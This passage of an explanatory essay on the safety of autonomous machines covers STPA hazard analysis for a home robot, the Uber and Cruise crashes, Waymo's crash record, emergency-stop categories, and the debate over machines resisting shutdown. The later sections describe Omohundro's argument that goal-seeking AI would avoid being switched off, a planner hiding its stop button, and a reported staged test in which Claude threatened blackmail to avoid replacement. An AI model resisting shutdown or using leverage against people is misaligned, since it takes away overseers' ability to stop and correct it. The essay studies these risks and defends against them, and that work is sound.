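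In an accident "without a fault", no part breaks, but the designers may still be to blame. Leveson and Thomas trace these accidents to flawed system design, so a supporter of existing practice can fairly call them ordinary engineering mistakes. But an engineer who checks only for broken parts will not find these mistakes.

Failure estimates also assume that failures occur at random, with a stable probability. Leveson and Thomas argue that software and people don't fit this assumption. A worn switch may fail on any given day, but a program that wrongly registers a vibration as a landing will do so whenever the same conditions arise.

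### Leveson's method applied to a home robot

Leveson's alternative, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), treats safety as a problem of control. The analyst therefore starts with the harm to prevent, such as a burn when a home robot hands someone a pan of hot oil, and works back to the commands that could cause it.

**Define the purpose.** The analysts list the losses they want to prevent, such as a burn, and the states of the whole system that could lead to those losses in the worst surroundings. Leveson and Thomas call these states hazards, though ISO uses the word differently. Here the dangerous state is hot oil near a person while neither the robot nor the person is holding the pan securely. Reversing it gives the safety constraint that one of them must hold the pan securely whenever hot oil is near a person.

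**Model the control structure.** The analysts draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what information comes back. The person gives the robot a task, the planning software sends commands to the arm and gripper, and cameras and force sensors report the results. Each controller has a "process model", its current picture of the situation. In *STPA Introduction*, Thomas (2024) uses a lander like the Mars craft to show how a wrong process model leads to a dangerous command. The computer disables the engines because its process model wrongly indicates that the craft is on the ground.

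The analysts identify unsafe control actions by asking how each command could be dangerous. *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements* lists four ways, and the table shows them for the command that opens the robot's gripper.

| How the command could be unsafe | Example during the handover |
|---|---|
| It is needed but not given | The person takes the pan and pulls, but the robot keeps hold and the oil spills |
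| It is given when it should not be | The robot lets go when the person is only pointing at the pan |
| It comes too early or too late | The robot lets go when the person touches the handle, before they have taken the weight |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The gripper opens only partway and the pan tips as it slides out |

**Identify loss scenarios.** The analysts ask why the robot might give each unsafe command, and why a safe command might not have the intended effect. The robot could let go too early because the person put a hand under the pan to steady it. The force sensor in the robot's wrist would register less weight, just as it would if the person had taken the pan, so the planner would send the command to open the gripper even though no part had failed. In another scenario, the planner correctly keeps the gripper closed, but the handle is greasy and slips out.

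The designer can turn these scenarios into requirements. The robot might have to wait to let go until the person has carried the full weight for a second and said that they have it. It may be better to remove the handover, in keeping with the three-step method, by having the robot always put hot pans on the stove and step back.

Analysts can get stuck on the scenarios. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) therefore proposes a more formal way to write them, partly so that reviewers can see which ones are missing.

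*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) uses STPA to analyse MammoBot, a prototype assistive robot with two arms that supports patients who cannot hold the position needed for a breast X-ray. Hospital staff can't hold these patients themselves because of the radiation. The researchers worked out the procedure with clinicians and patient representatives, then combined STPA with an older method that looks for missing, mistimed or incorrect information. Many of the hazards they found came from premature actions, poor timing and misunderstandings about the system's state, without any component failing. In response, the researchers set requirements that make safety depend less on a person acting at exactly the right moment.

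Leveson and Thomas report that in many comparisons STPA found every accident scenario that older methods found, plus others, at lower cost. They are the method's leading advocates, so independent comparisons would be stronger evidence. The method's emphasis on commands suits a home robot, which can do a huge range of tasks with fairly few basic movements. But whether a movement is dangerous depends on the objects and people around the robot, and nobody can list all of those in advance.

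Woodman, Winfield and colleagues (2012), in *Building Safer Robots*, explain why such lists stay incomplete. People in a home close doors, change the lighting and leave things on the floor, so the robot will often meet situations its designers never saw. The researchers also found that the probability of a hazard rapidly becomes harder to estimate as the surroundings become more complex. An analyst using STPA can note that the planner may mistake a crouching child for a stool, but only testing can show how often this happens.

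### The 2018 death in Tempe

Self-driving cars provide the best evidence on how well analysis and testing work. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an employee behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's records to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The entry for 1.2 seconds comes from Smart Cities Dive, a news site.

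| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman, and the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | The system reclassifies her as an unknown, stationary object |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches between "vehicle" and "other" several times |
| 2.6 | The system classifies her as a bicycle, at first a stationary one |
| 2.5 | It predicts that the bicycle will continue along the next lane |
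| 1.2 | It recognises that a collision is imminent |
| About 1 | The employee looks back at the road |
| 0.02 | The employee begins to steer |

The car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour. It had detected her early enough to stop. At 44 miles per hour, about 20 metres per second, it was roughly 110 metres away when the radar first registered her. The system could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared, so the distance it needed to stop was about:

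20² / (2 × 7) ≈ 29 metres

Each time the system changed its classification of the pedestrian, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not work out that she was moving steadily into the car's path. Fortune (2019) quotes the investigators' finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

Uber had also programmed the system to delay emergency braking by one second, because it feared that false alarms would cause needless hard stops. The employee was supposed to take over during that second, but the system did not alert her. By then a crash was unavoidable, and the system was not designed to brake hard just to reduce the force of an impact. The Volvo's own automatic emergency braking might have helped, but Uber had switched it off for self-driving tests. The NTSB found no report of a sensor or system failure during the trip.

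The investigators named the employee's distraction as the probable cause, because she had been looking at her phone and could probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force. They also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, the pedestrian's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

Uber later changed the system to keep an object's history after reclassifying it, and made the Volvo's emergency braking available during self-driving. According to Fortune, the company told investigators that its new software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

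The Tempe crash is good evidence that a system with no broken parts can behave dangerously, but weaker evidence that nobody could have found the behaviour in advance. People often cross roads away from crossings, so an ordinary risk assessment should have covered this. Switching off a working safeguard and relying on one bored person's attention also went against long-established practice.

### ISO 21448

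A year after the crash, ISO published a first version of guidance on this kind of accident, and in 2022 it issued the full standard, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*. It covers dangers that arise without a malfunction, because the specification is incomplete or the technology is not good enough for the conditions. It also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver trusting a driver-assistance system too much. A companion standard, ISO 26262, covers electrical and electronic faults in cars.

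The standard uses the term "triggering condition" for whatever brings out such a weakness. Low sun that blinds a camera is one example. In Tempe, the triggering condition was a person pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crossing. Engineers sort driving situations by whether they know about them and whether the car is dangerous in them.

| | The car behaves safely | The car behaves dangerously |
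|---|---|---|
| **Engineers know the situation** | Check that it stays safe after each change | Improve the car, or restrict where and when it drives |
| **Engineers do not know the situation** | No action needed, though nobody can be sure | Search for it by simulation, track tests and long drives |

The aim is to reduce the number of cases in the right-hand column. Engineers can work through known dangers one by one, but for unknown ones they can only keep searching and argue that few remain. Under the standard, manufacturers therefore keep looking for new dangers after the car goes on sale.

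ISO wrote the standard for road vehicles, so it doesn't apply to home robots, though a robot maker could borrow its method. Searching for dangerous behaviour would be harder in a house, which has nothing like the lanes, signs and traffic code that everyone on the road is supposed to follow.

### Safety cases

Since no list of dangers will be complete, someone has to decide when a company has searched enough. A safety case can support that decision. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in particular surroundings. Britain required safety cases for offshore oil and gas platforms after an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. In 2020, the American standards organisation UL published UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles that calls for a safety case and lists topics it should cover. The standard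 does not prescribe a particular technology or a fixed number of test miles.

A safety case starts with a main claim and divides it into smaller ones until each has evidence behind it. For a home robot, part of it might look like this:

- **Claim:** The robot will not expose people to an unreasonable risk of burns.
- **Supporting claim:** It never carries an open container of liquid hotter than 50°C.
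- **Evidence:** Test results for the temperature sensor, covering steam, shiny pans and a dirty lens.
- **Supporting claim:** If the sensor fails, the robot doesn't lift the container.
- **Evidence:** An analysis of the sensor's failures and a test of each one.

The structure of a safety case helps a reviewer find gaps. For example, the reviewer might ask what happens if the robot picks up a pan of cold oil and someone turns on the stove beneath it. In a safety case for its test car, Uber would have had to state who would brake during the one-second delay and give evidence that a person watching an automated car for hours would react in time.

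Waymo, which runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States, uses a safety case to decide whether its cars are ready. The overall aim is an "absence of unreasonable risk". The company groups possible hazards, sets criteria for each group and checks new combinations of software and hardware against those criteria before release.

The main weakness of safety cases is that companies usually write their own and want to conclude that their product is safe. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people preparing it already assumed the aircraft was safe because of its long record. An independent reviewer can help, but only if free to reject the safety case.

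### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. On its public data page, Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas. It counts every crash in which another road user or object made contact with one of its cars in traffic, whoever was at fault.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
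|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |

Waymo's cars had about three crashes with a serious injury or death, while human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. Waymo's cars also had 93 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The smallest improvement was in rear-end crashes, where injuries were 48 percent fewer, and a self-driving car can do little to stop the driver behind from hitting it.

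The human baseline comes from police records and mileage estimates for the counties where Waymo operates. It covers ordinary streets but not freeways, and Waymo gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. People don't report about 32 percent of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human rate for crashes causing any injury to compensate. It doesn't adjust the human rates for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes its cars look slightly worse on those measures than they are.

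The company produces these figures itself, but the crash reports are public and other researchers can repeat the calculation. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, an earlier peer-reviewed study by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, applied similar methods to 56.7 million miles. It found 85 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries, according to Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe, Arizona* (2025). The same article reports that the journalist Timothy Lee examined 38 crashes from an eight-month period and judged that other people had mostly or entirely caused at least 34.

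In an independent study, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found a less dramatic result. According to its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo had 68 percent fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police than human drivers did, and 81 percent fewer crashes that caused injury. The injury result is almost the same as Waymo's own. The reduction in reportable crashes was 76 percent in Phoenix but only 35 percent in San Francisco. In Austin, the rate was 4 percent higher than for human drivers, though the sample there was small.

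#### Limits of the comparison

The human baseline includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, and many who drive old cars. Waymo's cars may have a smaller advantage over a sober, attentive person in a new car. A study with the insurer Swiss Re partly addresses this. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 90 percent fewer injury claims than human-driven cars from recent model years, and 92 percent fewer than all human-driven cars.

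The record also covers only a few cities, none with much snow, and the cars can ask remote staff for help in confusing situations. A crash rate does not measure how a car behaves after a collision, which mattered in a 2023 accident involving Cruise, a rival company. Waymo is the only company that publishes its driverless mileage, so the IIHS could not calculate a crash rate for any other company. Waymo's record therefore shows that a self-driving car can be much safer than the average driver, but not that any particular competitor's car is.

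Crash rates can also fail to reveal a specific dangerous behaviour. In November 2025 the Austin school district said it had documented 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses since the start of the school year, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. Riggs, a researcher, told KQED that the cars were not entirely to blame in every case. In one incident on 12 January 2026, a worker in Michigan answered "No" to a prompt about the situation, and the car drove past a bus whose stop arms were still out. The NTSB reports that six vehicles in total passed that bus without a crash.

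These incidents caused no recorded injuries, but a child could have been stepping off the bus. The situation was foreseeable, since American drivers learn to stop for school buses. Waymo had a safety case and more than a hundred million miles of experience, but the problem still appeared in use. School Transportation News' *Investigation into Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continues Following Latest Collision with Student* reports that the problem continued after several attempts to correct it.

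### How many miles a test needs

Waymo does not yet publish a separate comparison for deaths because its cars have not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. This takes many miles because road deaths are rare even with human drivers, at 1.09 per 100 million miles in the United States in 2013.

Suppose deaths happen at random at an average rate of r per mile. The probability of driving n miles without one is then e^(−rn). To show with 95 percent confidence that a car's true rate is below r, a company must drive far enough that a car with rate r would have had only a 5 percent chance of getting through without a death:

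e^(−rn) = 0.05, so n = −ln(0.05)/r ≈ 3/r

For the human death rate this gives:

3.00 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, made this calculation well known in *Driving to Safety* (2016). They pointed out that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to drive the required distance. This assumes that nobody dies. After one death, the company would need about 435 million miles to reach the same confidence, and after two, about 578 million.

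Waymo's 271.3 million miles are close to the first figure, but its cars have been involved in fatal crashes. Bigad Shaban, a reporter for NBC Bay Area, described the first of these crashes in January 2025. A speeding vehicle hit a line of cars stopped at a traffic light in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a passenger in another car. Another fatal crash involving a Waymo happened in Tempe in September 2025. In August 2026, after the period covered by Waymo's figures, a man in Dallas died after an SUV knocked him into the path of a Waymo. According to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*, Waymo said its car had detected him and slowed to about 5 miles per hour.

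The San Francisco death should be counted even though the Waymo was standing still, because the human rate also includes deaths that a blameless driver could not have prevented. But dividing these deaths by Waymo's mileage and comparing the result with 1.09 would be unfair to Waymo. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. A company that counts every fatal crash involving its cars needs a baseline that counts human drivers' involvement in the same way. The baseline should also come from similar streets, because the national rate includes freeways and country roads.

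Serious injuries are more common than deaths, so their rate is easier to measure. At the human rate of 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, about 14 million miles without one would be enough to show an improvement. This is why the evidence that Waymo's cars cause fewer injuries is already strong, while the evidence on deaths is not.

The formula also assumes that the car stays the same throughout, but Waymo's 271.3 million miles combine many versions of its software. If each version needed its own 275 million miles, no company could finish testing one before the next was ready. In practice, engineers assume that most of the earlier evidence still applies, and use simulation and targeted tests to look for anything an update has made worse.

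### Task success and dangerous failure

Robots run by general AI models have a much shorter record, and most published results measure whether they finish a task. In November 2026, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* reported that a humanoid robot running DeepMind's models picked and packed car parts with 96 percent success in a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines. The same month, the testing company Artificial Analysis published *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, in which general-purpose language models controlled a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

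These numbers look alarming beside those for safety functions. Suppose the factory robot attempts one part a minute. A 4 percent failure rate would mean:

60 attempts per hour × 0.04 = 2.4 failures per hour

A safety function at performance level d, such as the welding arm's gate interlock, may have at most one dangerous failure per million hours. The robot's failure rate is more than two million times that limit.

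The comparison is misleading, however, because the factory robot's failures include harmless ones, such as dropping a part into the wrong tray, while an interlock's failure rate counts only failures that leave people unprotected. A robot can also complete its task dangerously. A home robot that delivers a cup of tea has succeeded, even if it swung the cup over a baby's head on the way. To match level d, no more than about one in 2.4 million of the factory robot's failed attempts could be dangerous, and its successful attempts would have to be harmless too. A success rate of 96 percent doesn't help anyone judge whether the robot meets that standard.

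Testing could in principle provide the missing number. By the same formula as for cars, showing that the rate is below one dangerous failure per million hours takes about three million hours of testing without one. That would require 1,000 robots to work eight hours a day for about a year, with unchanged software, in surroundings like those where customers will use them.

Engineers know from large numbers of identical switches how often a switch in an interlock sticks, and they can calculate the effect of adding a second switch and checking both. They can't do the same for a learned planner, because its mistakes depend on what it encounters. If the planner makes a mistake about a crouching child, a second copy will probably make the same mistake, so adding one gives little protection.

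Designers try to keep safety functions separate from the learned part of a robot. A white paper on robots in dangerous workplaces, *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems for Safe Use* (2021), recommends that a machine-learning system never control motors directly, and that a simpler "governor" that engineers can analyse check its output first. It also recommends combining several kinds of evidence. Mathematical proof is precise but may need a simplified model of the robot, physical tests are realistic but can't cover everything, and simulation falls between the two.

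Woodman and colleagues built an early version of such a governor. They wrote the safety constraints during the hazard analysis and put them into a separate program that could block the robot's commands. When they introduced faults into the controller of a simulated robot, the program consistently caught them.

With this arrangement, the planner can fail at its task 4 percent of the time as long as the governor keeps every failure harmless. Engineers then need to show very high reliability only in the governor, which is small enough to analyse thoroughly. But to recognise a child or a bottle of bleach, the governor would need learned perception, and engineers would again have to test something they can't fully analyse.

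### Learning from use

Supporters of existing practice can reply that no industry finds every danger in advance. Aviation became very safe by investigating accidents and changing aircraft, training and procedures afterwards. In a case Leveson and Thomas describe, the manufacturer of the Boeing 787's lithium-ion batteries had calculated that a cell would vent hot gas once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in January 2013. The US aviation regulator grounded the aircraft. It returned to service a few months later with a redesigned battery system, and nobody concluded that aircraft need a different kind of safety principle.

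Self-driving car companies can apply lessons from use even faster than airlines in one respect, because they can send a correction to every car overnight, while an airline has to retrain pilots one by one. If the correction contains a new mistake, that also reaches every car overnight.

Waiting for certainty can also cause harm. Waymo cites a RAND study which found that releasing self-driving cars when they are slightly safer than people generally prevents more harm than waiting years until they are much safer. This argument is strong for cars, because human drivers kill tens of thousands of Americans a year. It is weaker for a home robot that does the dishes, because people rarely injure anyone else while doing that job.

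Aviation also had institutions that made it possible to learn from incidents. Airlines must report serious incidents, independent investigators publish what they find, and a regulator can ground a whole fleet. Self-driving cars have part of this system. US companies must report crashes, but IIHS researchers had to remove hundreds of duplicate records and about a quarter of the reported crashes before they could use the data. The institute's president, David Harkey, said the reporting system was not good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously.

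There is even less incident data for home robots. A crash on a public street leaves damaged cars, witnesses and a police report, while most near misses in a kitchen leave no record outside the house. A parent who pulls a toddler away from a robot carrying hot oil may complain to the manufacturer, but nobody else is likely to hear about it unless the law requires the manufacturer to report it.

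## Whether an autonomous machine can be relied on to stop

Testing never finds every dangerous behaviour, so people also need a way to stop a misbehaving machine. Machinery practice assumes that every machine has a safe state, usually standing still without power, and can reach it. That is nearly always true of a table saw, but it is not true of a robot that has to balance. A self-driving car may misjudge which state is safe. Some researchers also argue that a machine pursuing a goal will have reason to avoid being switched off.

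### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. *Stop Categories*, by the robot-arm maker Universal Robots, summarises them. The table adds what each would mean for three machines.

| Category | What happens | Table saw | Welding arm | Walking robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The power goes off at once | The blade coasts to a halt | Brakes clamp the joints | It falls |
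| 1 | The machine stops under control, then the power goes off | The motor brakes the blade first | The arm slows down smoothly first | It can crouch first, if it still works |
| 2 | The machine stops under control and the power stays on | The motor stays live | The motors hold the arm in place | It keeps its balance |

According to a manual from the motor manufacturer JVL, the standard requires an emergency stop to be category 0 or 1, and the designer chooses between them based on the risk assessment. The emergency stop must also override every other function in every operating mode, so a robot whose planning software could overrule it would already break the standard.

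Even a saw can still cut after its power goes off, so Schneider Electric's *Definitions* warns people to stay out of a machine's working area while it coasts down. But all of the saw's dangerous energy is in the spinning blade, and friction removes it without any help from the control system.

A standing robot has energy because of its height, and cutting the power releases it. For a rough estimate, treat the robot as a stiff, uniform rod of length L that topples from upright about its foot. Its centre of mass falls by L/2, and all of that energy goes into rotation. The top of the rod then reaches the floor at speed v:

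v = √(3gL)

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. For a robot 1.7 metres tall:

v = √(3 × 9.8 × 1.7) ≈ 7 metres per second

That is about 14 times the limit of 0.5 metres per second that ISO's contact formula gave for a 23.9-kilogram robot striking someone's chest. A real robot bends as it falls and would hit a bystander before reaching full speed, but it could also be several times heavier than 23.9 kilograms.

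A category 1 stop gives the robot time to crouch or sit before the power goes off. However, this requires working motors, sensors and balance software, and a fault in one of those may be the reason someone pressed the button. A category 2 stop keeps the robot standing, but it can't serve as the emergency stop because it leaves the machine powered next to the person who wanted it off.

### ISO 25785-1 and robots that balance

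No published ISO safety standard covers this problem in factories. According to BSI, Britain's national standards body, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes machines that balance actively, ISO 10218 covers industrial robots but not the risks of their moving around, and ISO 13482 doesn't cover industrial workplaces.

ISO is writing a new standard, ISO 25785-1, to fill the gap. By mid-2026 it had reached the committee draft, an early version that ISO's members comment on. According to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, the draft covers robots with "actively controlled stability", meaning they need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. They may have two legs, four legs or balancing wheels. A second part, on installing such robots for particular jobs, will follow.

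The definition is based on balance because the industry could not easily agree on what a humanoid is. Carole Franklin, who directs standards work at the American automation association A3, told ZDNet Korea (2026) that robots vary too much in how many arms, legs and wheels they have. ISO approved the project in May 2025. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it and hope to publish in about May 2028. Franklin called that schedule fast for a standard.

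Companies are already putting such robots to work. Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans* reports that some humanoids weigh nearly 200 pounds (about 90 kilograms), though their makers know of no serious injuries caused by one. Agility, an Oregon company, keeps its robots inside a plexiglas cage at a car-parts factory, the same solution as the welding arm's fence. Neura Robotics designed its 176-pound humanoid so that after a fault it tries to recover its balance and, if it can't, collapses onto itself. Dexmate avoids the problem by using a wheeled base with the battery and electronics low down. Under the three-step method, Dexmate's design removes the hazard, while Neura's makes it less severe.

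The new standard, ISO 25785-1, will not cover homes or the hazards of dangerous loads such as acids and molten metal. For robots outside industry, ISO refers readers to standards such as ISO 13482, whose revision, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, is a final draft awaiting approval. Another ISO standard, *Robotics — Performance criteria and related test methods for service robots* (2026), tests how well legged robots walk. A robot could do well on those tests without having a safe way to stop, and ISO states that the standard is not meant for verifying safety requirements.

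### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

Where a self-driving car stops can matter a great deal, so engineers program it to reach a "minimal risk condition" when something goes wrong, often by pulling over to the side of the road. On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, severely injured a pedestrian in San Francisco while trying to pull over.

Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructed a crash involving a Cruise robotaxi from reports that Cruise had commissioned. A woman was crossing against the signal when a human-driven Nissan hit her in the lane next to the Cruise car. The impact threw her into the path of the Cruise car, which braked too late and hit her at 18.6 miles per hour. The front wheel ran over her, and the car stopped with her underneath.

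The car then stood still for about a twentieth of a second. Its software had wrongly registered a side impact and was programmed to pull over after one, so the car drove towards the kerb. It dragged the woman about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour. Her body made a wheel slip, the software treated the slip as a fault in the car's movement, and the car slowed to a stop. Without the wheel slip, it might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

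Cruise's technical investigators found no hardware or software failure, so the harm came from the system's specification. A side camera had the woman's feet and lower legs in view throughout, but the software did not recognise that she was trapped. The investigators acknowledged that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and checked before driving on.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes the pullover as a way to minimise both safety risks and "other disruption" after a collision, two aims that can conflict. Stranded Cruise cars had been blocking traffic in San Francisco, and Koopman suggests that public criticism may have influenced the design. He argues that a short wait for remote staff would have been justified despite any pressure to clear the road. The staff connected within about five seconds, but the car was already moving by then.

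The fenced welding arm avoids this mistake because it needs a separate start command from a person. The Cruise car had stopped but could start moving again without one, like the driverless forklift in Washington State. Existing machinery practice therefore already had a suitable principle, which is that a person must restart a stopped machine. That principle can't apply to every stop on a road, however. For example, a car that has stalled on a railway crossing should not wait for a remote operator to answer.

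Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and wrote an update that would have kept the car stationary. It estimated that a collision of this type, with a risk of serious injury, could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles, or 0.01 to 0.1 times per million miles. Waymo's rate for all crashes with a serious injury or death is 0.01 per million miles. One bad rule about what to do after a crash could therefore cause serious crashes at one to ten times the total rate for a good self-driving car, and a company could easily drive several million miles without discovering the problem.

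Cruise also made it harder for others to learn from the crash. Koopman reports that more than 100 people at the company knew about the dragging when it began briefing regulators and the media, but that it did not volunteer the information to everyone it briefed. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

### Omohundro's argument about self-protection

The Cruise car kept moving because its software had misread the situation. A machine might also fail to stop because staying on helps it achieve its goal. Some ordinary tools have protective parts, so the tool argument's claim that they do nothing to protect themselves is too strong. But none plans ahead to keep its owner from switching it off.

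Stephen Omohundro, an American computer scientist, argued that goal-seeking machines would be different. He used a chess-playing robot as his example because it seems so harmless. The argument, from Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, has four steps:

1. The machine chooses the actions that it predicts will best achieve its goal.
2. If someone turns it off, it plays no more chess.
3. Actions that lead to its being turned off therefore score badly, and actions that prevent this score well.
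4. So the machine will try to prevent it.

Almost any goal that takes time, not just winning at chess, gives a machine the same reason to stay on, even if it has no fear or instinct to survive. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. Asimov gave his robots self-protection as the Third Law, but Omohundro argues that it would arise without anyone programming it.

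Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, called such tendencies drives because they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". He was therefore warning designers to take precautions, not predicting that every robot will fight its owner. But he thought simple precautions would fail, arguing in the talk that an intelligent machine would treat a barrier to improving itself as another problem to solve.

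The same reasoning applies to a home robot told to clear the table and make tea. Suppose its planner scores plans only by whether the table is clear and the tea is made. If the planner predicts that someone will press the stop button halfway through, a plan that starts by moving the button out of reach will score higher than one that leaves it in place.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states the comparison as an inequality. Let V be the value that the machine's own criterion gives to a way of acting, given what has happened so far. The criterion favours staying on when:

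V(continue) > V(stop)

The inequality does not always hold. It may fail if the job is finished, if another machine is taking over, or if the criterion gives weight to obeying an authorised stop. Even when it holds, the machine resists only if it can affect the interruption and its software selects an action that does so. A home robot, for example, can't plan to hide its stop button if its planner has no representation of the button.

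### Objections to the argument

The most common objection to Omohundro is that a machine's drive to preserve itself would have no source. In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in 2019, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun argued that animals have a survival instinct because natural selection gave them one. They argued that machines did not evolve and so need not have this instinct, and that machine intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

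This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that intelligence brings a desire to live, but it doesn't address Omohundro's argument, which applies to any machine that has a goal and can plan. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) complained that very smart people kept disputing a point his nine-year-old nephew could explain to his friends.

In *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't* (Human Progress, 2026), the philosopher Maarten Boudry points out that no chess engine resists being switched off just before checkmate. Its goal covers only one game or even one move, and people can give other machines similarly limited goals, such as doing a job only while running and always subject to further instructions. Boudry would also reject Asimov's Third Law, on robot self-preservation, because he thinks a machine should be indifferent to an authorised shutdown.

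The chess engine is weak evidence because it can only choose moves on a board, so it would behave the same way whether or not Omohundro was right about machines with more options. Limited goals are a better answer, but they are the kind of deliberate precaution that Omohundro asked for. The remaining disagreement is over how easily designers can build them in. Boudry suggests setting a machine's reward to zero if it resists shutdown. That works only if the training process can detect resistance, and it could miss a machine that puts the stop button in a drawer, because this may look like tidying up.

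Other critics accept that machines may have some reason to stay on but doubt how much follows from it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that what helps with one goal may not help with all of a machine's goals taken together. Staying on helps the home robot make tea, but if it also has the goal of stopping when told to, staying on defeats that goal. The paper concludes that the argument needs substantial further assumptions before it supports a forecast of catastrophe, and that the argument from experiments needs more evidence.

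The philosopher Dmitri Gallow has argued that picking a machine's goals at random would only bias it towards resisting shutdown, not guarantee that it resists. *The Veto Variable* (2026) replies that the incentive to resist does not depend on random goals, because a goal that needs an hour of operation must be set back by a shutdown after half an hour. But the paper concedes that the strength of this incentive is unknown, so it is not enough to predict what the machine will do.

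Much of this literature is about whether AI could permanently disempower humanity. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) treats resistance to shutdown as only one premise in the argument that it could, not as evidence that machines will seek such power. A home robot's maker can leave the question of disempowerment open, because a robot carrying hot oil is a safety problem if it is even slightly harder to stop than it should be.

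#### How training could produce the drive

Training might lead a machine to value staying on even if nobody intends it to. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an odd way this could happen. Suppose a designer wants a robot to shut itself down at the end of a job and rewards it for each step towards shutting down. If the robot learns to value the steps themselves, it may do best by staying on and repeating them forever.

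Language models could also pick up the behaviour from human writing. Boudry describes a staged test in which the model Claude, working in a fictional company that planned to replace it, threatened to reveal an executive's affair unless he cancelled the plan. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton concluded from another such scenario that chatbots "want to survive like we do", according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026). Boudry thinks Claude was only continuing a story whose details all pointed towards blackmail.

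He may well be right about that test, which is poor evidence of a lasting motive. But he also accepts that a model playing a deceptive role can do real damage. If a home robot's planner acted out a story about a robot that refuses to be switched off, the person trying to switch it off would be in as much danger as if the motive were the robot's own.

### The off-switch game

Most of these proposals try to remove a machine's reason to resist. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, looked for conditions in which a machine would have a positive reason to let people stop it. They analysed a simple game between a person and a robot. The robot's aim is to benefit the person, but it isn't sure what the person wants. It has an action in mind and three choices:

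- **Act** without giving the person a chance to intervene, for example by disabling the off switch.
- **Defer**, by announcing the action and waiting. The person then either lets it go ahead or switches the robot off.
- **Switch itself off**, which has a value of 0.

Suppose the home robot is thinking of throwing out a pile of papers. There is a 0.7 probability that they are rubbish, in which case clearing them is worth +10 to the owner. There is a 0.3 probability that the pile contains something important, which makes the action worth −20. If the robot acts at once, the expected value is:

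0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = 1

This is better than switching itself off, so a robot with only those two choices would throw the papers out. If it defers to an owner who always decides correctly, the owner allows the action when it is worth +10 and stops it when it is worth −20:

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

Deferring is worth 6 more than acting. The robot has no reason to disable its switch, because the owner will use it only when the action would have been a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that if the person decides rationally, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and it is better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad.

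#### When the person makes mistakes

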